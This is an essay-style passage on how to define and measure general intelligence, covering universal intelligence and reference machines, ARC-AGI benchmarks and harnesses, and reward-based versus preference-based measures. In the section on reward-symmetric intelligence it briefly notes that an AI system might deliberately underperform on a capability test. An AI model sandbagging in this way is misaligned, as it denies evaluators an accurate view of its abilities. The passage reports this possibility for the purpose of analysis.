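If a choice of machine is unavoidable, one machine may still be more natural than the rest. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's unsuccessful attempt to find it. He defined a process that moves at random from one machine to another and is more likely to move to machines that the current one can simulate with a short program. The machines visited most often in the long run would have been good candidates, but Müller proved that the process never settles into a stable pattern.

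A more modest proposal is to accept a machine only if it and a standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. This would exclude the indifference machine if the agent's lifetime were long, but it wouldn't exclude the dogmatic one. By Leike and Hutter's estimate, the dogmatic machine from the example needs at most about 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The standard machine also needs only a short program to simulate the dogmatic machine if the policy is as simple as doing nothing. Someone would also have to choose the standard machine, which brings back the original problem.

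Practice before the test might make the choice of reference machine less important. Legg and Hutter suggested letting agents train on sample environments first. Legg and Veness, writing four years before the dogmatic prior was introduced, expected AIXI to do well on any machine after such practice. But a dogmatic AIXI that chooses its own actions will follow its policy during practice too, so it will never learn that disobeying is safe. An examiner could force it to disobey and let it see that nothing terrible happens, but the examiner would have to know what the agent needs to unlearn. Practice also helps limited agents less than it helps AIXI, and Legg and Veness expected the choice of machine to keep mattering for them.

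Leike and Hutter mention a different repair, making the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that, on average over time, approaches the best performance still available to it, whichever machine supplied its weights. However, it has to try actions even when there is good evidence that they are extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by entering an inescapable trap, since it will soon be doing as well as anything can do there. In any case, more exploration improves the agent but does not change the measure, so Υ would still rank agents differently on different machines.

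The most promising reply is to choose a machine because it resembles the real world. Legg and Veness explain that a language like Lisp, which handles lists concisely, favors environments built out of lists, while one like Prolog favors environments with logical rules. A machine more elaborate than the BF language they used could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. At the extreme, Υ would become a simulation of reality in which each challenge was as likely as it is in life, but such a machine would be much harder to build.

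Hibbard's version is less ambitious. He would write environments in an ordinary programming language, with numbers for actions and observations and limits on program length. In short programs that do arithmetic, similar actions tend to have similar results, as they often do in physics. The minimum length keeps a few trivial environments from dominating the score.

These proposals give up some of what made Υ attractive, because a designer who matches the weights to reality has to decide whose reality to match. A deep-sea fish and an accountant face very different challenges. The proposals therefore resemble Goertzel's pragmatic general intelligence, where the user supplies the weights explicitly. Weights matched to reality are still better than weights that depend on an arbitrary machine, because people can check them against facts about the world and argue about them.

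Leike and Hutter concede that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a gold standard. Υ can't provide a ranking that holds for every machine, but its scores are still meaningful. They can be used to compare agents on a specified machine, and if one agent leads on many machines that nobody designed to favor it, that is good evidence of broad ability.

### Generality relative to four things

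Majumdar defines general intelligence only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them (the weighting), a measure of performance and a resource budget. Given these four, a system must meet nine requirements. The simplest is breadth, which requires the system to reach a set standard on nearly all tasks drawn from the distribution. Others include learning within a task, transferring experience between tasks, using tools and knowing how likely it is to succeed.

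Majumdar argues that general intelligence is fragile even under a fully specified definition. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks, and a system fails on 1%. Moving 6% of the total weight to any one task it fails puts at least 6% of the weight on failures, so the system no longer qualifies, even though it hasn't changed.

The paper claims that "arbitrarily small" shifts can do this, but the proof covers only shifts larger than the tolerated share of failures. The claim is false for the system in the example, which keeps its status because moving 3% of the weight can raise its failures to 4% at most. A tiny shift can change the status only of a system already at the limit. A related proof about robustness to altered tasks has a similar gap, because it treats any failure as a violation although the definition allows a few.

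The proof also relies on the worst possible shift, in which all the extra weight lands on a task that the system fails. Ordinary changes in use, such as a new group of customers, would rarely shift the weight this way. Majumdar's result describes hostile use fairly well, because hostile users look for failures and repeat them.

Majumdar's second argument is that no procedure can certify general intelligence in every case, and that no system can reliably certify its own. It relies on Rice's theorem. Under that theorem, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on what the program does and some programs have it while others don't. Meeting Majumdar's nine requirements is such a property.

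Rice's theorem rests on the fact that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Suppose an agent that qualifies is changed so that it first runs some other program to the end. The new agent qualifies only if that program finishes. A procedure that could always determine whether an agent qualifies could therefore also determine which programs finish.

But this trick needs an agent that may run forever, and Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget. An examiner can run one until its time is up and see whether it has done anything useful. If there are finitely many tasks, the examiner could in principle try them all, although that might take impractically long. Rice's theorem is about programs without such limits, so the proof doesn't establish the result for the agents in Majumdar's definition.

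Even for unlimited programs, the theorem rules out only a certifier that is right about every agent. It allows a certifier that sometimes returns "don't know," as well as a proof about one particular agent. Majumdar goes too far in calling self-improvement through certified successors ill-posed, because a system could reject every successor it couldn't verify, even if that meant losing some good ones.

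The paper's strongest part is therefore its simplest, the requirement to state the tasks, weights, performance measure and budget. This requirement also helps clarify a public argument between two of the best-known people in AI.

### "General" and "universal"

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence." According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, at which he said "we suck" because people have too little memory to search through many sequences of moves.

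Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialize somewhat in the problems it learns from. But he considered brains "extremely general" because a system with the right architecture could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He counted both the human brain and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

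Goldfeder, LeCun and two co-authors responded in February 2026. They use Legg and Hutter's definition of universal intelligence. General intelligence in Hassabis's sense seems to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task, given enough time and resources. They deny that people have either kind. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems."

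Hassabis and LeCun disagree largely because Hassabis asks what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, while LeCun asks what it can do with the resources it has. Both answers could be right, but neither is a good test of generality. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, because a cheap laptop with unlimited memory could run any learning program anyone might write. LeCun's standard is too hard to meet, because nearly all possible functions have no pattern to learn. If all functions count equally, every finite system handles a negligible fraction of them, so a person and a thermostat would be about equally specialized.

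Chess doesn't settle the matter either. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since programs that are easy to write play far better. That is a fair point about his performance, but generality depends on how many different things a system can do or learn, so losing to a specialist at one of them is weak evidence against it. Tasks that people can't learn to do well at all, such as echolocating like bats, are better evidence for LeCun.

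Goldfeder and colleagues think an ability that covers only some tasks should not be called "general," and they call Chollet's phrase "general" in a limited sense a contradiction in terms. They say the wording matters because people who believe that humans are general tend to make imitating humans the goal of AI. That is a good reason to state the range of tasks, but not to give up the word, since people already understand that a general hospital treats only humans.

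## Skill or the learning of skill: what the ARC-AGI tests show

People who agree on the tasks and their weights can still disagree about whether to credit a system for what it can do or for how it acquired that ability. Chollet's formula is based on the second, but nobody can calculate it. Alongside it, he published a set of puzzles as a practical substitute, now called ARC-AGI after their original name, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The best AI systems now score above 95% on all three versions, at least under favorable conditions, but it is harder to tell whether they got there by learning efficiently.

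### How puzzles stand in for the formula

The designers of ARC-AGI can't measure the difficulty, built-in knowledge and experience in Chollet's formula, so they try to control them.

To limit the role of built-in knowledge, the ARC-AGI tests use only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some things act on purpose, along with simple geometry and arithmetic. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) note in *ARC Prize 2025* that children usually acquire this knowledge before the age of four. The puzzles contain no words or learned symbols, such as green for "go". To limit the role of experience, the first two versions give only a few worked examples, typically three. To keep the difficulty high, the designers give every puzzle its own rule and keep the puzzles for official scoring private. They also include only puzzles that ordinary people have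 solved.

If the ARC-AGI tests work as intended, a higher score means more efficient learning. Their main weakness is that the designers control what knowledge a puzzle requires but not what knowledge a system already has.

### A puzzle from each version

ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019. Each puzzle shows pairs of colored grids, before and after some change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get every cell right. One puzzle uses a four-by-four grid with some blank cells, which the solver must fill so that every row and column contains each of four colors once. Chollet and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved this puzzle with 96 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, while its Deep Think version used 138,000, but both get the same credit.

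ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires more steps of reasoning. In one puzzle, a key shows small colored shapes with different numbers of holes, and the solver has to give each gray shape elsewhere in the grid the color of the key shape with the same number of holes. The hard part is realizing that the holes determine the color. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the technical report on the third version, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from version 1 and about five minutes to solve one from version 2.

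ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with 135 small turn-based games in March 2026. ARC Prize published 25, uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, and reserves another 55 for its competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. In the game ls20, for example, the player moves a block through a maze. Passing over a certain spot changes a symbol, and the player completes the level by reaching a door once the symbol matches the one on the door. Someone pressing keys at random would beat the first level about once in 355 tries, but later levels combine more ideas and are much harder to beat by chance.

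The designers also borrowed from Chollet's use of program length to check that the games were different enough. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

### Counting moves

In ARC-AGI-3, the score depends on how many moves the player needs on first seeing a game. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and an AI system completes it in *a* moves, the system scores (*h*/*a*)². With a baseline of 10, a system that takes 20 moves gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* caps the score for a level at 115%, so that a lucky shortcut can't dominate the result.

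Each level is weighted by its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many moves as the baseline on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%. The final score is the average over all games.

Only moves that affect the game count toward the score. ARC Prize intended this to penalize brute force, and it does penalize a system that blindly tries moves in the game. But a system can run through thousands of possibilities in its reasoning before each move without losing points, so the invented Searcher would do well.

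The human baseline is the median performer among those who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two if an even number completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best performer, but switched to the median in April 2026 after finding that one unlucky early choice could ruin a good player's score.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* states that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one, not that a typical person could complete them all. In the published data on the 25 public games, players completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another. The baseline excludes people who got stuck on a level, so an AI system that matches it everywhere does much better than the average participant.

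A system can also get a perfect score without matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize describes a perfect score as requiring this. If a system takes twice the baseline number of moves on level 1 of a five-level game but earns the maximum of 115% on the other four levels, its weighted average is 109%, which ARC Prize caps at 100%.

### The record so far

The winner of the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. By 2024, the best competition score was 53.5%, achieved by a system that kept training on each puzzle's examples during the test. In 2025, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24%. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen's system won with 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The commercial model GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's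 *Results*.

ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly unsolved to nearly solved in about six months. No leading model reached 1% when the test launched, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that those two later models scored below 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 almost quadrupled GPT-5.6 Sol's record, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra then received two very different scores, which ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

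| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI revised five of the metrics it had published at Astra's launch, but ARC Prize ran these tests itself. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

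### Does the score belong to the model?

A harness is the software around a model that controls its inputs, tools and memory. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. It raised Astra's score and cut the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $19,000. Even the cheaper run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize's payments to its human testers came to less than $20 a game.

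Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The best evidence for the title's claim is that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", far above its best result with the standard harness.

But the harness alone can't explain the score, because similar features helped an older model, Sol, much less. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described testing Sol with its reasoning preserved and its conversations condensed. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as many output tokens, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). Astra did far better on the semi-private games,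 which are harder.

The official harness had been discarding Sol's private reasoning after every move, and once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it discarded the earliest messages too. Sol could see its earlier moves but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. This may also explain why effort matters so much more with the official harness. Astra's score with that harness rises from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum, while its score with the adapter stays at about 98%.

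People remember their plan from one move to the next, so the adapter score seems the better measure of how well Astra can learn a game. The standard score is more useful for comparing models under identical conditions. The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness but loses to it with the adapter. Chollet told The Decoder that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue" but is acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

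Harnesses that contain a strategy for the games raise a different problem. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness in which models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. With this harness, unmodified models reached 99% on the public games. NVIDIA (2026) raised Opus 5 from about 30% to 100% on the same games with its own agent system. But anyone can study the public games in advance. To illustrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

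An early test showed how poorly such gains can transfer. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the games, then tested them on the rest of the public set. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. In Chollet's terms, a strategy that people write into a harness is built-in knowledge. A general-purpose memory is much less specific to the task, so there is less reason to discount the score.

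### Learning or preparation?

Some AI models are trained on ARC-style puzzles. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI said that the training data for o3-preview, an early version of its o3 model, included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think also showed signs of such training while solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The puzzle represented colors only as numbers, and the instructions didn't include the name ARC-AGI or a key to the colors. The model's reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC-AGI does. Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model, but they couldn't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it helped.

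Keeping the test puzzles private doesn't solve this problem. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, most private puzzles would resemble ones the model had already seen.

CompressARC is at the other extreme, with 76,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) against billions in a large language model. It starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, so its only built-in knowledge is what its designers put into the method. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes each on one graphics card, and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. These scores are much clearer evidence of learning from a few examples than a higher score from a model with unknown training data.

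ARC Prize deliberately made the private games in version 3 unlike the public ones, to make preparation less useful. Skill at the older puzzles doesn't guarantee success on the new games. Meta's Muse Spark Open, for example, scores 89% on version 1, 57.5% on version 2 and 0.42% on version 3. These scores fit either a model that had practiced on grid puzzles or one that reasons well but can't explore or find a goal by itself.

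Specialized preparation can still work on unfamiliar games. The research group Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that entrants had to run their systems offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours. The games were hidden, so the winning system must have learned something about each one as it played. But its developers built it for this competition, so its score shouldn't be taken as a measure of general intelligence.

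Astra is a general-purpose model, and ARC Prize's observations suggest that it works out the rules. It turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves. Simple memorization can't easily explain this on games that ARC Prize had kept private. But practice on similar games could have taught Astra to explore, write down rules and plan. This possibility fits Patel's suggestion that extensive training might be what makes a model a quick learner. Astra would then learn these games efficiently and owe much of that efficiency to earlier training.

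People bring prior knowledge too. Many of the testers had presumably played video games and would expect levels to get harder and lives to run out. They also see a picture, while a model may receive a grid of numbers and have to work out where the objects are. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception, not planning. ARC Prize disagrees, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game without any change in how it received the grid. That shows perception wasn't the obstacle in that game, but it could still be one in others.

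A developer could separate learning from preparation most directly by training two copies of a model, one of them without any puzzle games resembling ARC-AGI-3. If both did about equally well, that kind of practice couldn't explain the score. Testers without access to the training data could write games whose rules contradict what an experienced player would expect, so that familiar habits lead to wasted moves. A good learner would soon adjust, while a system that relied on practiced patterns would keep making the same mistakes.

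Records of play could also help distinguish learning from prior knowledge. ARC Prize already estimates the fewest moves that someone who knew the rules would need. Even the best first-time players need more, because they have to explore. A system that played almost perfectly from the start in games whose rules nobody could guess by looking probably had relevant knowledge already. A system that explored and then stopped repeating its mistakes was probably learning.

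Testers could separate the effect of the model from that of the harness by running several models with several general-purpose harnesses on the same hidden games. The existing scores, which cover part of this experiment, suggest that memory helps every model tested both with and without it, and that some models can use it much better than others.

### From games to research

People can learn much more than games with a few levels. A test closer to scientific work would ask a model to invent a method of training AI as good as one that human researchers devised after the model's training data ended. If the human method were older, the model might recall it instead of inventing one.

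AI systems have already made discoveries in mathematics. Faisal mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. ARC Prize sees such successes as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through a problem once somebody has stated it formally. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can produce new ideas.

Testing for genuinely new ideas in ARC-AGI-4 may take the series away from its original purpose. In December 2024, Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Coming up with new ideas is hard for most people too. If ordinary people do badly on ARC-AGI-4, a low AI score won't be evidence of the gap Chollet described.

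## Whether the goal must come from outside

Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to discover the goal of each game, but ARC Prize has already decided what counts as finishing a level. One complaint about formal definitions of intelligence is that they all assume a fixed external goal like this, and so can't do justice to an agent with aims of its own. The phrase "fixed external goal" runs together three claims:

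1. The agent always tries to maximize a single signal.
2. Someone or something other than the agent decides what counts as success.
3. The agent has one final aim that never changes.

In a driving test, the standard for success can differ from the candidate's own goals. The examiner decides what counts as passing. The candidate wants to pass but may also want to save fuel and get home for lunch, and might give up driving next year. The test can still measure how well the candidate drives.

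### What each definition assumes

Legg and Hutter come closest to accepting all three claims. Their agent always seeks more reward, so "in a sense its goal is fixed", but the environment determines what is rewarded. They decided against building a particular goal into the agent because that would limit each agent to one goal.

The formula for Υ requires less than this explanation does. It counts any rule for choosing actions as an agent, whether or not the agent wants anything, and adds up the rewards that result. Υ therefore requires an outside standard of success, but the agent doesn't have to pursue a single signal or keep the same final aim.

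Teaching the goal through rewards makes failure hard to interpret, as Legg and Hutter note about animals. An animal that fails may be unable to solve the problem, or it may never have found out what the problem was. ARC-AGI-3 has the same ambiguity. A system that wanders around a maze for 200 moves may be bad at planning, or it may not have realized that it should reach the door.

Goertzel gives the agent its current goal directly. The goal can change from one period to the next, but whoever uses his formula still chooses the goals and their weights. He doubts that real minds maximize any single quantity. He wants early AGI systems to pursue several objectives at once, including human safety, and he expects advanced ones to revise their own goals. His formula gives no credit for such revisions, and a system would lose points for abandoning an assigned goal for a better one.

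In Chollet's definition, the task's scoring function sets the standard of success, and the system may receive full, delayed or no feedback about its score. He assumes that the system aims to produce skillful programs and explicitly declines to model why. That assumption is reasonable for software that developers have trained toward an objective, but less so for a bored child, whose low score may have little to do with ability. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain test has the same limitation, since a grader scores the system's answers whether or not it is trying to do well.

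All these definitions therefore need someone other than the agent to decide what counts as success. Legg and Hutter argue that if an agent had no goal, or no wish to act on one, its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. "Unobservable" may be too strong, because a researcher might examine an idle agent's internal model of the world and find it very accurate. But their argument explains why a behavioral measure needs some standard of success. The agent also shouldn't set that standard itself, because it could then count everything it did as a success. Neither argument shows that the agent shares the examiner's standard.

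### Capable agents that don't want the reward

The forum post *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* imagines a machine that is extremely good at making paperclips. It would be a mistake to call the machine stupid because it makes few staples. In the same way, Υ can underrate any agent that is good at something other than collecting reward.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) extends Υ to include punishments, with rewards running from −1 to 1, and works out how agents score if they seek low rewards or ignore rewards.

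The Two Coins Game can illustrate their result. Suppose each coin lands heads 80% of the time, and a correct guess about the number of heads earns 1 while a wrong guess earns −1. A reversed version of the game swaps these two rewards. The table gives the average reward per round once each agent has learned how the game works.

| | Ordinary game | Reversed game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
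| Seeks punishment | −0.92 | −0.28 | −0.60 |
| Always guesses 2 | 0.28 | −0.28 | 0 |

The reward seeker guesses 2 in the ordinary game, where it is right 64% of the time, and 0 in the reversed game, where it is wrong 96% of the time. The punishment seeker does the opposite, so it gets the lowest score even though it understands the coins equally well.

A reference machine is symmetric if every environment has the same K as the version with its rewards reversed. Alexander and Hutter build such a machine by starting every program with a keyword, POS or NEG, that determines whether its rewards keep their sign. (The AIQ test uses its first bit for the same purpose.) They prove that with a symmetric machine, if an agent treats punishments as rewards and rewards as punishments but is otherwise identical to another agent, its Υ is exactly minus the other's. An agent that ignores rewards has a Υ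 of 0.

A score of zero is a bigger problem than a negative score. A very negative score at least shows that the agent has some skill. But an agent that ignored rewards while skillfully pursuing some other project would score zero, the same as one that repeated a single action forever.

Following instructions wouldn't help. Suppose the agent sees a sign with instructions to open a particular door. On a symmetric machine, a world where opening that door earns 1 has the same weight as an otherwise identical world where opening it earns −1, so an agent that obeyed the sign regardless of rewards would average 0. In everyday life signs are usually helpful, so symmetry is a substantial assumption about which worlds to expect.

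Alexander and Hutter see symmetry as a way to remove a bias, because treating positive numbers as good is only a convention. They offer it as a partial answer to Leike and Hutter's question about what makes a good reference machine. Symmetry alone excludes few bad machines, since anyone can add the keyword to a machine that has other faults. With the keyword, Hibbard's chess machine would measure almost nothing except skill at one chess game and its reversed version.

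One could instead use the absolute value of Υ. Alexander and Hutter compare a punishment seeker to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test, which is as hard as getting every question right and so may be deliberate. They consider the two measures equally valid. Υ measures performance, and its absolute value measures the ability to push rewards consistently toward either extreme.

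But taking the absolute value helps only consistent agents. An agent might toss a coin before each game to decide whether to play to win or to lose. It would play skillfully every time, yet its Υ, and therefore the absolute value, would be 0. The same is true of the agent that ignored rewards in favor of its own project.

A low Υ can therefore mean that an agent is incapable, uninterested or deliberately underperforming, as a system might in a capability test. A high Υ is much less ambiguous, because an agent can't collect a lot of reward across many environments without the ability to do so, whatever it wants. It makes sense to treat Υ as evidence of the least an agent can do, so a low score is only weak evidence that the agent couldn't do better.

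### Can one number express every goal?

Even a perfectly cooperative agent might have a goal that rewards can't represent. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and has to turn the same way in both, either left or right. A designer gives each turn a reward that depends only on the room and the direction. Left-left and right-right must each earn more in total than either left-right or right-left. But the two good routes together earn the same four rewards as the two bad routes together, so no choice of rewards works. David Abel and colleagues drew attention to tasks of this kind in 2021.

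Υ doesn't have this problem, because rewards in its environments can depend on everything that has happened so far. The reward in the second room can therefore depend on which way the agent turned in the first.

A memory doesn't help with absolute priorities. Suppose a hospital thinks no amount of money justifies any extra risk of a death. If a certain sum adds 0.001 to the reward and a death subtracts 1, an agent that maximizes expected reward will take the money whenever the extra risk is below 1 in 1,000. Different numbers would change how much risk the agent accepts for the money, but it would still accept some.

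Defenders of reward can reply that this preference is unreasonable, since people accept a tiny risk of death whenever they drive to a shop. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes the theorem behind this reply, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If someone's choices between gambles meet a few conditions of rationality, that person acts as if maximizing the expected value of some number. An absolute priority violates one of the conditions. In 2023, Michael Bowling and colleagues set out the conditions preferences must satisfy for a reward signal to represent them. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether every intelligent agent ought to satisfy those conditions, and a definition of intelligence that relies on reward effectively assumes that it should.

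Rewards also can't favor a genuinely random choice in a single case. Suppose two patients have an equal claim to one treatment, and the fair way to choose is to toss a coin in one's head. The reward can depend only on which patient gets the treatment. An agent that tosses the coin therefore has an expected reward equal to the average of what it would earn by always choosing the first patient and by always choosing the second, so it can't do better than both. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proves more generally that, roughly, an agent that scores strictly higher than all similar agents must be deterministic, so access to true randomness never raises the best score. Over many patients, rewards could depend on whether the choices were balanced, but an agent could earn them by following a fixed schedule.

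The position of zero can also matter. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which strategy is best if an agent has to play a fixed number of rounds. But if the agent is free to stop, it has to compare the rewards for playing with the value of stopping, which is zero. Alexander and Hutter point out that such an agent should never leave a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollar, and should immediately leave one that always pays between −1 and 0.

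Using several goals at once instead of a single signal would avoid some of these limits. Goertzel suggests looking for agents that can't do better on one goal without doing worse on another. The drawback is that many pairs of agents then can't be ranked, because each does better than the other on some goal. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) accepts a similar drawback. It defines general intelligence as the ability to reach many different goals in many different settings, but argues against putting that ability on a linear scale. In both approaches, the evaluator still decides which goals count.

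### Judging an agent by its own preferences

The paperclip machine would do well on a measure that used its own preferences as the standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed one. Rank all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, then find the fraction that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The agent's optimization power is

log₂(1 / fraction)

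An outcome in the best 1/1,024 of the possibilities counts as 10 bits, and the second best of eight equally likely outcomes counts as 2 bits. The scale is the same whether the goal is to make paperclips or staples.

An observer first has to find out what the agent prefers. After any irregular sequence of 30 coin tosses, one could suppose that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky rules this out by asking whether the supposed preferences shorten the description of events. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is takes information, so assuming the mind exists has to save more information than that in predicting what happens. If a coin always lands heads, adding that it wants to doesn't make the description any shorter.

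The computer scientist Richard Sutton took a similar view in 2016. According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, he held that having a goal is a property of a system's interaction with an observer. He thought we should say a thermostat has a goal if that helps us understand what it does. On this view, even an agent's own goal depends partly on someone else's interpretation.

An agent's score can depend on how the observer interprets its goal. Suppose a smoker says he wants to quit but keeps smoking. He has failed if the observer believes him, but succeeded if the observer infers his preferences from his behavior. *Measuring Optimization Power* offers a way to choose the better prediction, but predicting what someone will do doesn't establish what he was trying to do.

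The observer must also supply a starting probability for each outcome. The forum post *How to measure optimisation power* objects that the usual explanation, in which a one-in-a-million result would take a million random tries, doesn't specify what a random try is. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If the starting probabilities don't reflect this difference, both tacos count for the same number of bits. But for the probabilities to reflect it, someone must first work out how hard the task is in each place, which is most of what the measure was supposed to reveal.

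The same commenter imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. If the calculation treats all possible worlds alike, pressing the first button demonstrates vastly more optimization power, although pressing either takes about the same ability. Rich and powerful people present a related problem, since they can bring about unlikely outcomes without being especially clever. For this reason, Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than as optimization power in a single field. His definition requires judgments about resources and breadth that the number of bits doesn't include.

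Ranking outcomes also discards information about how much better one is than another. The second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is almost perfect or almost worthless. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to correct this by measuring how much better each outcome is than the worst one. But then adding an imaginary catastrophe with a probability of zero can reduce the score to almost nothing, because nearly all the value would come from avoiding the catastrophe.

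Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a formal relative of optimization power that deals better with contrived goals. It applies to the agent's whole way of behaving, π, instead of a single outcome. The agent has a goal-directed intelligence of at least g bits if there is some goal U, and some set of beliefs about the world, such that every program π′ that achieves U at least as well, judged by those beliefs, satisfies

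K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D + g

D measures in bits how far the beliefs depart from a standard starting point that favors simple worlds. Suppose the goal takes 50 bits to describe, D is 30 bits, and the shortest program that does as well as the agent is 400 bits long. The agent then has at least 320 bits of goal-directed intelligence.

The goal "do exactly what this agent does" fits any agent, but describing it takes about as many bits as the agent's own program, so the agent scores close to zero. A rock also scores close to zero for lying still, because the program for doing nothing is extremely short. The paperclip machine can score highly because a short goal accounts for very complicated behavior.

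If an observer fixes the goal and the beliefs, Kosoy's measure is essentially optimization power with programs in place of outcomes. *PreDCA*, which describes an alignment protocol by Kosoy, uses a version based directly on the logarithm of a probability, as in Yudkowsky's measure.

Kosoy's measure also depends less on the reference machine than Υ does. Changing the machine changes g by at most a constant but can reverse a ranking under Υ. That constant could still be large compared with a score of 320 bits, so the advantage is greatest for agents with very high scores. Given enough time, a short program that tries every possible plan can match a very clever one in a simple world, so Kosoy also defined a version that penalizes the use of time and memory.

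This is the best attempt here to judge an agent by its own standard, but it still needs an outside criterion. A rule for which goals are simple enough to attribute to the agent replaces an evaluator's judgment of which outcomes are good. Several goals might also fit the same behavior. Kosoy conjectured that highly intelligent agents have essentially well-defined goals, but later thought that the original formal statement was false. A commenter on *PreDCA* raises a problem specific to people, which is that a goal inferred from a flawed human brain might be coherent but differ from what that person would value if much wiser.

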